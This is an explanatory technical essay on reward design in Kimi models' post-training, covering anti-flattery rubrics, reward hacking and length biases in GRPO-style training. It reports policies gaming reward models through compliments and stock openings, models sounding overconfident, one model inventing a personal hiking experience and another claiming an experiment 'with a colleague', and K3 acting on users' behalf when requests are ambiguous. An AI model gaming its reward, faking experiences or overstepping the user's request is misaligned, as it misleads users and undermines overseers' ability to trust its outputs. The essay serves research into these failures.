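K2's best result on open-ended tasks came in creative writing. Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer version of the benchmark that DeepSeek and Alibaba used, reports creative writing separately from difficult technical requests. *Kimi K2* gives these win rates, in percent:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85.0 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.8 | 48.7 |
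| Claude Opus 4 | 68.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 59.8 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 59.3 | 39.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6 | 51.6 |

K2 led the other two Chinese models by about 25 points in creative writing and 15 on hard prompts. If the self-critique system worked, we would expect an especially large lead in creative writing, which depends most on the critic. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (Breunig, 2025) also connects K2's rubrics to its writing. It contrasts K2 with R1, saying that DeepSeek avoided evaluation by language models at every stage of R1's post-training. That overstates the difference, since V3 judged the preference pairs for R1's helpfulness model.

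The benchmark can't show how much the rubric contributed. K2 has over a trillion parameters, far more than the other two Chinese models, and its pretraining data, fine-tuning examples and hand-selected samples also differed. As with R1, the training resembled the test, because a language model compares pairs of answers in both. If K2's critic and the benchmark's judge both favor vivid imagery, K2 would score well whether or not human readers liked its writing.

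Moonshot also tested K2 on its own set of Chinese requests, based on real user queries. K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o and lost 17.0%, with the rest tied. Against DeepSeek-V3-0324 it won 59.6% and lost 16.9%. Moonshot keeps the questions private to prevent overfitting, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Moonshot also doesn't say whether people or a model picked the winners.

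User votes avoid the problem of AI models sharing the same tastes. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena (Chatbot Arena), based on more than 3,000 blind votes. But users vote on whole answers, so a win could come from K2's knowledge, code or prose. To measure the rubric's effect, Moonshot would have to train K2 with and without the rubric and have people compare the two versions. Still, the ranking suggests that training a model against flattery needn't make it unpopular.

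### K2.5: rubrics for agents too

For its next major model, Moonshot replaced K2's single self-critique reward on general tasks with generative reward models (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). It now applies them to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce things such as web pages, as well as to chat. Checkable tasks still use rule-based rewards.

Moonshot says these judges value helpfulness, readiness of the response, relevance to the context, an appropriate level of detail, the look of what the model makes, and strict instruction following. The list doesn't mention flattery or neutral tone. Moonshot introduces the list with "such as", so the rules against flattery may still apply, but it didn't publish the rubrics this time.

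To make reward hacking harder, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics suited to different kinds of task. A policy that learns to score well under one rubric by, say, adding elaborate headings may gain nothing under another. This works only if the rubrics differ in how they treat the behavior being exploited. If none of them addresses praise, using several gives no more protection than using one against a policy that compliments users to raise its score.

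Moonshot also describes these judges as working "on top of verified reward signals". For K2, checks and the critic seem to have applied to different prompts. If Moonshot adds the two rewards together in K2.5, a coding agent could get one reward for passing the tests and another for how it presents the result. When every attempt in a group passes the tests, only the judge's scores would differ, as in the all-correct groups with the compliment bonus, so the model could learn to flatter even from programming tasks.

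How strongly such preferences affect training depends on the scores. Moonshot calls the new judges "fine-grained evaluators", which suggests that they give graded scores instead of just ranking the answers. The K2.5 objective still subtracts the group's average score without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small difference in graded scores would remain small. The objective also leaves out any token whose probability under the current policy has moved too far from its probability under the policy that wrote it, whether the answer scored well or badly. Moonshot says this was essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

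K2's rubric could also have affected K2.5 through imitation. Moonshot fine-tuned K2.5 on answers from K2 and its reasoning version, K2 Thinking. If K2 had learned to start with the answer, K2.5 would have been trained on many such openings before reinforcement learning began, whatever its new judges rewarded.

### K3: nine teachers

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot trained nine experts, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and then distilled them into one student model. As with V4, the student learns from its own answers, but here the reward for each token depends on how likely the expert was to write it compared with the student. If the student gives "Great" a 30% chance as an opening and the expert gives it 5%,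 the reward for writing "Great" is $\ln(0.05/0.30)$, or about −1.8. Moonshot limits the size of this reward to keep the training signal from varying too much, according to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*.

The expert depends on both the domain and the effort level, so K3's behavior in ordinary conversation comes from three general experts, which may differ from one another. Anyone measuring flattery in K3 should record the effort setting, because a result at low effort may not hold at maximum effort.

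Neither Neurohive nor arxiviq covers how Moonshot scored the general experts' answers to open-ended requests, but Neurohive does describe a successor to K2's check for false claims. In some agent tasks, the reward depends on the final state of the software environment, so an agent gains nothing by just saying it has finished. One checking program gives the agent feedback as it works, and a second, hidden program tests it on different cases.

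In its K3 launch announcement, Kimi (2026), Moonshot says K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, because its training emphasized long and difficult tasks. K2's engagement rubric, by contrast, had encouraged follow-up questions where they were useful. Moonshot advises developers who want K3 to stay within set limits to state them in its instructions. It also concedes that using K3 is still noticeably less satisfying than using Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

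## Kimi K2's rules against compliments and self-praise

When Kimi K2 ranks its own answers, it applies two prescriptive rules that Moonshot published in an appendix to *Kimi K2*. The "Initial Praise" rule prohibits beginning an answer with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" The "Explicit Justification" rule prohibits any sentence or clause that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request, though an answer may still describe its own content.

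The "Initial Praise" rule is stricter than the core rubric on objective interaction, which penalizes only unwarranted flattery. Opening with "Good question!" breaks the rule even when the question is excellent. But the rule covers only the opening, so only the core rubric penalizes a compliment at the end of a reply, such as "You clearly have a gift for this."

The rule against "Explicit Justification" can prohibit useful sentences. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter of at most 200 words. "At 180 words, the letter stays within your limit" breaks the rule because it explains how the answer met the request. "The letter is 180 words long" tells the user almost the same thing, but is allowed because it only describes the content.

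### Why a judge might reward these habits

Moonshot says the prescriptive rubrics "aim to eliminate reward hacking". It doesn't report how often K2's answers contained compliments or self-praise, or how much either raised the score, but both plausibly could. For example, a judge may accept an answer's false claim to have met the requirements. Moonshot's hack-check layer checks for such claims in instruction-following tasks. The "Explicit Justification" rule also covers true claims, so the critic doesn't have to determine which are true.

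Compliments probably raise a response's score through the critic's preferences, which K2 learned partly from preference data. Under the core rubric on engagement, the tone should also suit the conversation, and the critic could easily count a compliment towards that.

Judges make mistakes that a policy can exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a policy against one judge and evaluated it with three others from different model families. In some of their disagreements, the training judge gave credit for rubric criteria that the other judges marked as unmet.

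Reinforcement learning can also turn a reward model's small preference for a harmless phrase into overuse of that phrase. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to write a counselor's next reply to a patient. A scalar reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences scored the replies. Over 200 training steps, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 towards the end of training.

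Baldo and colleagues then repeated the training with penalties. Every five steps, a language model searched 32 sampled replies for habits that seemed to raise the reward model's scores, and could add one penalty. Another model checked every reply and subtracted 0.5 from its reward for each penalized habit. "Okay" spread as before until a penalty covered it. The benchmark score towards the end of this run was 3.84.

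This suggests that a rule against a particular opening can work, though the reward model here was scalar and "Okay" isn't a compliment. It also shows that a short, fixed list like K2's can miss many habits. The method found 20 in counseling alone, and more than 90% of the replies from the model trained without penalties showed at least one of them. If K2's critic favored answers that open with "Let's be honest", neither of the two published rules would penalize that opening.

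### The same two habits at Ant Group

Researchers at Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, and Zhejiang University encountered both habits while training Qwen3-30B-A3B with rubrics to produce Rubicon-preview. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in August, about a month after K2's release. It doesn't cite Moonshot's report, so they may well have found the problem independently.

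The team built more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both, but used only about 5,000 training examples. Each rubric has several criteria with graded scores and weights. Before training, the team had the base model answer the candidate prompts and dropped those on which it scored very high or very low.

The team trained the model in two stages, first on instruction following and then on creative and emotional tasks, because the goals conflicted. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions, by 5.9 points. Training only on instruction following lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2 points.

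In early runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit individual criteria. Huang and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in answers with abnormally high rewards, then wrote a defense rubric against praising the user's question or the answer itself. Finding these habits in such answers supports Moonshot's view that they are reward hacking.

Under the published defense rubric, a language model checks whether the first sentence of an answer praises the question with words such as "great", "interesting" or "important". "This is a great question" counts as a match, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field. The model then searches the whole answer for self-praise, including closing notes that call the answer accurate or well structured.

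An answer with either feature gets a score of zero, whatever its other merits. K2's critic is allowed to weigh its rules against its own preferences, and Baldo and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the score. If a judge gives a complimentary answer 9 points and a plain one 8, subtracting 0.5 still leaves the complimentary answer ahead, while a score of zero puts it behind.

However, the zero also applies to otherwise good answers. An accurate warning about a drug interaction scores zero if it starts with "Great question", while a wrong answer without praise keeps the judge's score.

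Some of the results for the finished model were:

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rubicon-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| EQ-Bench3 (emotional intelligence) | 73.4 | 79.6 |
| Judgemark v2 (judging other models' writing) | 56.2 | 69.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 63.8 | 59.4 |

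Across seven mostly open-ended tests, the average rose from 65.3 to 70.5, above the 68.1 of the much larger DeepSeek-V3. More than a third of that gain came from Judgemark, which doesn't measure the model's own writing. Huang and colleagues say the training preserved reasoning ability. The average over five reasoning tests barely changed, but programming performance fell by more than four points. In a separate evaluation, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that Rubicon-preview beat its base model on Arena-Hard v2.0 but did worse on IFEval and another instruction-following test.

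None of these tests counts compliments. Huang and colleagues report that the defense rubric made training more stable and allowed longer runs, but they give no figures comparing training with and without it. Their work therefore supports the claim that compliments and self-praise can earn reward more strongly than it supports the claim that banning them improves the answers.

### A flawed business plan

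A rule against compliments does much less about deference. Suppose a user plans to sell lunch boxes for $9 each that cost $11 to make and deliver, and expects to turn a profit at 10,000 boxes a month. K2 writes three answers:

- **A:** "What an exciting idea! The plan is solid, so start with office buildings."
- **B:** "The plan is solid, so start with office buildings."
- **C:** "You lose $2 on every box, so 10,000 boxes would lose you $20,000 a month. Change the price or the costs first."

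The "Initial Praise" rule counts against A but doesn't distinguish B from C, since neither contains a compliment. To choose between them, the critic has to recognize that the plan loses money.

The table below shows how the rule could change the rewards. It assumes that the critic ranks answers with compliments higher when no rule forbids them, ranks approval above criticism if it misses the flaw, and always follows the rule. Each reward is the answer's share of comparisons won minus the group average, though Moonshot hasn't confirmed that it scores answers by their share of wins.

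| Critic | Rule | A: praise and approval | B: plain approval | C: names the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the flaw | None | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Misses the flaw | No opening compliments | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Sees the flaw | None | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sees the flaw | No opening compliments | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

If the critic misses the flaw, the rule moves A from first place to last and B moves up to first, so training now favors bad advice without the compliment. C gains a little, only because A now ranks below it. The rule reduces deference indirectly, because flattery and approval often come together and penalizing flattery also removes some of the approval. This effect ends once the policy stops writing compliments, because the critic then compares only answers like B and C.

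The rule can work against candor. If K2 wrote "Good question! You lose $2 on every box", a critic that treated the rule as binding would rank this answer below B, even if the critic worked out the arithmetic correctly. K2 is free to weigh the rules against its own judgement, which could prevent this.

*Kimi K2 personal review, part 1* (Ramendik, 2025) includes a conversation in which K2 adapts its answer to the user without complimenting her. The prompt introduced the user as a liberal woman from San Francisco and asked whether K2 would rather have a smaller government with fewer services or a bigger one with more. K2 chose the bigger government "given your values". When Ramendik asked about this, K2 said it would give a libertarian rancher the opposite answer.

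Ramendik considers this honest, which is reasonable when the question is about values and the response makes the adjustment explicit. Adjusting the answer about the lunch boxes in the same way would mean deferring to the user's mistake. Another user replied to the review that Moonshot had not fully eliminated sycophancy, because K2 still "gets too excited".

### The side effect Moonshot admits

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favor answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, partly because they reward direct, decisive answers. For example, if a user asks whether to take a job in Leeds or Lisbon, a critic looking for one definite answer could rank "Take the job in Lisbon" above "Lisbon, if you can live on the lower salary", even though the second may be better advice.

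Moonshot's other reason is that the prescriptive rules prohibit self-assessments, disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong". Yet neither "Initial Praise" nor "Explicit Justification" bans hedging. "Explicit Justification" is about why an answer is good, and "I might be wrong" suggests that it may be bad. The February 2026 revision of the report contains both the two rules and the statement that they prohibit hedging.

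Moonshot may have left a third rule out of the list, or the critic may have applied "Explicit Justification" to any remark in an answer about the answer's own quality. Moonshot also says that hedging phrases "are often penalized", which sounds more like an observed tendency than a ban. Anyone who copies the two published rules might therefore get a model that avoids compliments but lacks the bias toward confidence.

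If the critic did penalize hedging, it would have discouraged K2 from expressing real uncertainty as well as from hedging needlessly. Suppose K2 wrongly believes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, nine years too early. A critic that misses the mistake and dislikes hedging would rank "It opened in 1923" above "I think it opened in 1923, but I'm not sure", even though only the second answer gives the user a reason to check the date. Training would then teach K2 to leave out the doubt whether or not it knew the date.

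### Bluntness and overconfidence

K2's bluntness and overconfidence could both come from a critic that penalizes everything except the substance of an answer as filler. Such a critic would penalize both "Good question!" and "I might be wrong". Moonshot could separate the two by forbidding praise and rewarding expressions of doubt when the answer turns out to be wrong. But overconfidence is also common in models whose developers have published no rule against hedging.

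The most direct comparison is a forecasting test in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025). It uses 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved after 1 October 2025, so the models couldn't have memorized the outcomes. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. All figures below are percentages, and the last two columns show how often a model was wrong when its confidence exceeded the given level.

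| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Wrong when above 70 | Wrong when above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 27.1 | 20.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1 | 79.4 | 25.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7 | 81.7 | 32.3 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3 | 80.1 | 30.3 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3 | 73.7 | 24.7 | 14.7 |

A well-calibrated model is wrong less than 10% of the time when its confidence is above 90%. K2 was wrong 31.1% of the time, and its error rate was no lower at high confidence than at moderate confidence. But Qwen3 and GPT-5.2 did about as badly, so K2's result may not be due to its rubric.

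K2 gave a confidence of 90 or more only about 60 times in this test, too few to distinguish it from Qwen3 or GPT-5.2. Nel asked models how confident they were that the answer was "yes", but some that answered "no" probably gave their confidence in "no" instead. Nel calculated the overall calibration scores as if every number were the probability of "yes", so those scores are less reliable than the error rates in the table. Nel also describes K2 as "reasoning-enhanced", so the model may have been the later K2 Thinking instead of the original K2.

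Other tests confirm that the problem is widespread.

 

*MSQA* (2026), a test of culturally specific knowledge in several languages, found that most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the badly overconfident models, although it had the lowest error rate at high confidence in Nel's test, so a model's calibration on one kind of question is a poor guide to its calibration on another. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol was also overconfident in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), reporting about 98% confidence but being right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated.

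A model can also be more accurate than most and still rarely decline questions it can't answer correctly. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but a much lower hallucination rate, 26%.

The confidence figures all come from asking models for a number, but K2's critic judges ordinary prose, where doubt appears as "probably" or "I'm not sure". K2 could give a sensible number when asked and still leave such words out of its answers, which is the behavior Moonshot warns about.

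Moonshot's own factual tests don't measure this either. K2 rarely invented facts when summarizing documents, with a hallucination rate of 1.1% on one test. From memory, it answered 31.0% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4.1. The SimpleQA score doesn't distinguish confident wrong answers from admissions that K2 didn't know.

Ramendik's review praises K2 for its lack of sycophancy but calls it "way too sure" at times and reports frequent small errors in configuration files. K2 also described an experiment it had supposedly run "with a colleague". One user's experience can't show what caused these problems, and Ramendik later found that lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduced the errors.

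Rubicon-preview made up something similar, and its style rubric is a likely cause. Asked when it had felt most alive, the model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The original Qwen3 model had replied that it doesn't experience emotions or personal moments as humans do. Huang and colleagues present the new answer as a success for the rubric, under which any hint of artificiality counts as a significant failure. "I'm an AI" would therefore probably lose points, although it's the honest answer. The new answer also includes the line "My body was a symphony of ache", which fits poorly with the rubric's requirement for short, plain sentences and restrained emotion.

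Moonshot wrote that future versions of its rubrics might handle uncertainty more carefully. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't include calibrated uncertainty among the values it lists for its judges, though the list isn't complete. The report says that reinforcement learning on images improved calibration on some tasks, but its figures measure accuracy, such as a rise from 84.7% to 86.4% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. A model can become more accurate and remain just as overconfident about the questions it still gets wrong.

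## Length: what training rewards and how long the outputs are

Reasoning traces and final answers get longer for mostly different reasons. A model that has learned to give succinct answers, as Kimi K2's rubric requires, can still generate 30,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

Traces grow mainly because longer thinking often leads to a correct result. Suppose attempts of 8,000 tokens solve a problem 60% of the time and attempts of 2,000 tokens solve it 30% of the time. A reward that checks only the result will then favor the longer attempts on average, without measuring length at all. The scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its three reasoning modes, from *DeepSeek-V4*, suggest how much thinking can matter:

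| Test | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| MCPAtlas (using tools) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

Thinking triples the score on HMMT, but going from High to Max mode adds only about one point there, compared with 11 on Apex. Length doesn't fully explain these differences, because DeepSeek also trained the modes differently.

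Final answers to open-ended requests can also grow because a judge may treat length as a sign of effort or completeness. To prevent this, DeepSeek matched the lengths of the two answers in each of R1's preference pairs. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 for every extra 100 words, and a policy writes four equally good answers on how to descale a kettle, with 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the next answers will tend to be longer. Unlike an opening compliment, which is either present or absent, length can keep increasing, so this pressure continues until the judge scores longer answers lower or the answer reaches a limit.

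### How GRPO treats long wrong answers

The training formula can also affect length, even if the reward doesn't. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer. Leaving out the two mechanisms that keep updates small, the direction of an update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, is the direction that makes the whole answer more likely. GRPO therefore treats an answer as if its advantage were $A_i/|y_i|$, which shrinks as the answer gets longer.

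Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this makes wrong answers longer. They propose a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which replaces the answer's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek later did for V3.2. With two right and two wrong answers and a constant of 2,000, the two methods compare as follows:

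| Answer | Tokens | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | +1/500 = +0.0020 | +0.5/2,000 = +0.00025 |
| Right | 2,000 | +1/2,000 = +0.0005 | +0.5/2,000 = +0.00025 |
| Wrong | 500 | −1/500 = −0.0020 | −0.5/2,000 = −0.00025 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −1/2,000 = −0.0005 | −0.5/2,000 = −0.00025 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because developers set the overall size of the updates separately. GRPO penalizes the short wrong answer four times as strongly as the long one, so a policy that can't solve a problem will drift towards long wrong answers. It also reinforces the short right answer more than the long one. Dr. GRPO treats both lengths the same.

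The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, outputs got longer as the reward rose. After the reward started to level off, outputs kept getting longer with GRPO but largely stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

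R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer during training, and many people took that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the formula may have caused some of it. They also found phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in the output of V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from, before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, but its responses with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

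Other experiments had similar results. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simplified training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned only from right ones. *R²PO* (2026) reported that GRPO training raised the average length of wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. That test used only 100 grade-school mathematics problems, so the increase may be based on very few wrong answers.

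*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO gave longer wrong answers than right ones. This finding alone doesn't show that GRPO caused the difference, because in the *R²PO* figures wrong answers were already a third longer before GRPO. Hard problems tend to produce both more work and more mistakes, whatever training formula the developers use.

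### When the same bias makes outputs shorter

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, point out that the bias pushes a policy that is mostly right towards short answers and one that is mostly wrong towards long ones. They think the two pressures usually nearly balance within a single GRPO step, so the effect there is small.

The researchers found a stronger effect in GSPO, a later algorithm from Alibaba's Qwen team. GSPO also divides by length, but it limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. With commonly used settings, it discards more of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The right answers then dominate the update, and the formula favors the shorter ones among them. When the researchers trained the same Qwen2.5 vision model with both algorithms and otherwise identical settings, its outputs became longer with GRPO and shorter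 with GSPO.

Their correction multiplies each answer's contribution by its length. Outputs grew again, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored up to 6.9% higher on AIME 2024 than with GSPO. So removing a length bias shortened outputs without hurting performance in one experiment, but lengthened them and improved accuracy in another. The choice of training problems also affected length. With GSPO, the vision model's outputs shrank on one dataset but grew when the researchers added harder mathematics problems.

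Moonshot's Kimi models largely avoid this bias, so any long traces they write must have another cause. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists a Kimi team method among those that don't divide by each answer's length. The objective in *Kimi K2.5* divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives every token the same weight.

DeepSeek found another source of length bias in its own computing cluster, where jobs can be interrupted at any time. If DeepSeek regenerated interrupted answers from the beginning, short answers would be overrepresented in training because they are more likely to finish without interruption, and the model would learn to write shorter ones. With a 5% chance of interruption per 1,000 tokens, for example, a 2,000-token answer finishes uninterrupted 90% of the time, and a 20,000-token answer only 36% of the time. For V4, DeepSeek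 saves every token as the model writes it, so an interrupted answer can continue where it stopped.

### The length penalty of Kimi k1.5

Developers can also control length deliberately. Published methods differ in which part of the output they limit, and in whether they train the model to write less or just cut off its output during use.

| Control | What it limits | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 length penalty | Trace and final answer together | Reward in training |
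| Kimi K2 token budget | The whole output, which has no separate trace | Cut-off and penalty in training |
| Kimi K2.5 Toggle | The whole output, but mainly the trace | Reward in alternating phases of training |
| DeepSeek-V4 modes | Mainly the trace | Different penalties in training; the user chooses the mode |
| Qwen3 thinking budget | The trace only | Limit set at use |

Moonshot introduced its penalty in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) because outputs grew a lot during reinforcement learning. Longer outputs improved results but cost more, and Moonshot notes that people often dislike overthinking. For each answer in a group, it calculates

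$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\text{len}_i - \text{len}_{\min}}{\text{len}_{\max} - \text{len}_{\min}}$$

where $\text{len}_i$ counts both the trace and the final answer, and the minimum and maximum are those of the group. A right answer gets $\lambda_i$ as its length reward. A wrong answer gets $\lambda_i$ only if it is negative, and otherwise 0, so it never earns anything for being short. Moonshot adds the result to the ordinary reward with a weight it hasn't published. The last column assumes a weight of 0.2:

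| Answer | Tokens | Length reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,000 | +0.50 | 1.10 |
| Right | 8,000 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

Here correctness still matters far more than length. But because the formula uses only relative lengths, it can exaggerate tiny differences. If a group has two right answers, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 1,010, they get +0.5 and −0.5, just as they would if the second had 10,000. The penalty disappears only when all the lengths are equal.

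Groups with no right answer are a bigger problem. If two wrong answers have 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, their length rewards are 0 and −0.5. The training method subtracts the group's average, which leaves the shorter answer with a positive value, so the model learns to stop sooner on problems it can't yet solve. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by switching off its length penalty for such groups. It also counts only the tokens in the reasoning trace, so that the penalty doesn't shorten the final answer too much. Moonshot's version doesn't distinguish between the trace and the final answer, so a policy can earn the same reward by cutting 200 tokens of useful explanation as by cutting 200 tokens of repeated checking.

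Moonshot did notice that the penalty could slow down early training. It therefore trained without one at first and added a constant penalty later.

Moonshot also tried four ways to transfer what the model had learned from long reasoning to a version with short reasoning. The first was to average the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model. In the second, the model wrote eight solutions to a problem, and Moonshot used the shortest correct one as a training example. The third trained the model on pairs of solutions, with the shortest correct solution as the preferred one. The rejected solutions were longer, and included correct ones at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one. The fourth was a second round of reinforcement learning with the length penalty and a much lower maximum length.

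The short version of k1.5 scored 94.6 on MATH-500, against 96.2 for the long one. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it scored 60.8, against 77.5. Brevity lowered the score only slightly on problems that the model could solve fairly directly, but much more on those that needed a search.

### From fixed budgets to alternating ones

When training K2, Moonshot set a token limit for each type of task. It cut off any answer that exceeded the limit and penalized it. *Kimi K2* explains that longer answers can help with complex reasoning, but that in other areas the benefit often doesn't justify the extra tokens. K2 doesn't generate separate reasoning before it answers, so the limit covers everything the user sees, including any working.

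A budget like this prevents extremely long replies but doesn't encourage brevity below the limit. If the budget for advice were 1,000 tokens, it would treat replies of 250 and 950 tokens the same, and only the critic could rank the shorter one higher. Moonshot says the budget made K2 significantly more efficient, but doesn't report the limits or the size of the improvement.

By the time of K2.5, Moonshot had found a drawback. Models trained under strict budgets learned to cut their reasoning short and couldn't make good use of more tokens when they were allowed them. Its solution, called Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one phase the model trains normally, up to the maximum length. In the other, the reward for answer $y_i$ to problem $x$ is

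$$\tilde r(x,y_i) = \begin{cases} r(x,y_i) & \text{if } \bar r(x) < \lambda \ \text{ or } \ |y_i| \le \text{budget}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the model's average score on the problem, and $\lambda$ is a threshold, whereas in k1.5 it was the length reward. The budget is a percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training. Moonshot hasn't published which percentile it uses.

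Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the budget for a geometry problem is 8,000 tokens. If the model solves the problem 80% of the time, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens gets a reward of 0 in the limited phase and 1 in the normal phase. If it solves the problem 30% of the time, the limit doesn't apply in either phase. The model can therefore keep thinking at length about problems it finds difficult, without the pressure to give up early that the k1.5 penalty creates.

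Toggle also stops rewarding shorter answers once they fit within its fixed budget, whereas the k1.5 formula always gives the shortest right answer in a group the highest score, however short the answers have become.

Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, where it cut output tokens by 25–30% on average with almost no loss in performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer, which suggests that most of the reduction came from the trace. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened outputs on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general knowledge.

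Moonshot's published budget reward applies to tasks with a checkable result. It could also shorten traces in ordinary conversation, since the reduction in length carried over to other subjects, but Moonshot gives no figures for chat.

### Modes and limits that users can choose

In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gave each of V4's three modes its own length penalty and context window (the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once). Think Max has a weaker penalty and an extra instruction, placed before the conversation, to put in maximum effort, take no shortcuts, and write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis. Long traces in this mode therefore come partly from training and partly from the instruction.

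DeepSeek says the penalties result in different lengths of reasoning, but doesn't give their formula or say whether they also count the final answer. Non-think mode has no reasoning trace, so any penalty there must apply to the answer. DeepSeek (2026) says in the V4 model card that the model is meant to balance reasoning ability with output length so that it suits everyday use.

Qwen3 lets a user set a thinking budget, which is a maximum number of thinking tokens. When the model's reasoning reaches that limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that the user has limited time and the model must give its solution now. The model then writes its final answer from whatever reasoning it has completed.

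Alibaba didn't specifically train Qwen3 to answer when a limit cuts its thinking short. The ability emerged after the model had learned both to think at length and to answer immediately. Applying the limit involves no reward, so it doesn't teach the model to think more efficiently. The limit also doesn't restrict the final answer, which could get longer if the model finishes an interrupted calculation there.

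### Tokens spent on reasoning tests

In February 2026, Moonshot published the average number of output tokens for four models on the same seven tests. All of them were reasoning before they answered, and Moonshot used Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting in its main comparison. The table gives each model's score, with thousands of tokens in brackets:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
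|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.1 (25) | 94.5 (30) | 93.1 (16) | 95.0 (15) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 95.4 (27) | 89.4 (35) | 92.5 (19) | 97.3 (16) |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 91.1 (24) | 89.2 (32) | 90.2 (18) | 94.5 (15) |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 81.8 (36) | 78.6 (37) | 78.3 (27) | 83.1 (18) |
| LiveCodeBench | 85.0 (18) | 82.6 (25) | 83.3 (16) | 87.4 (13) |
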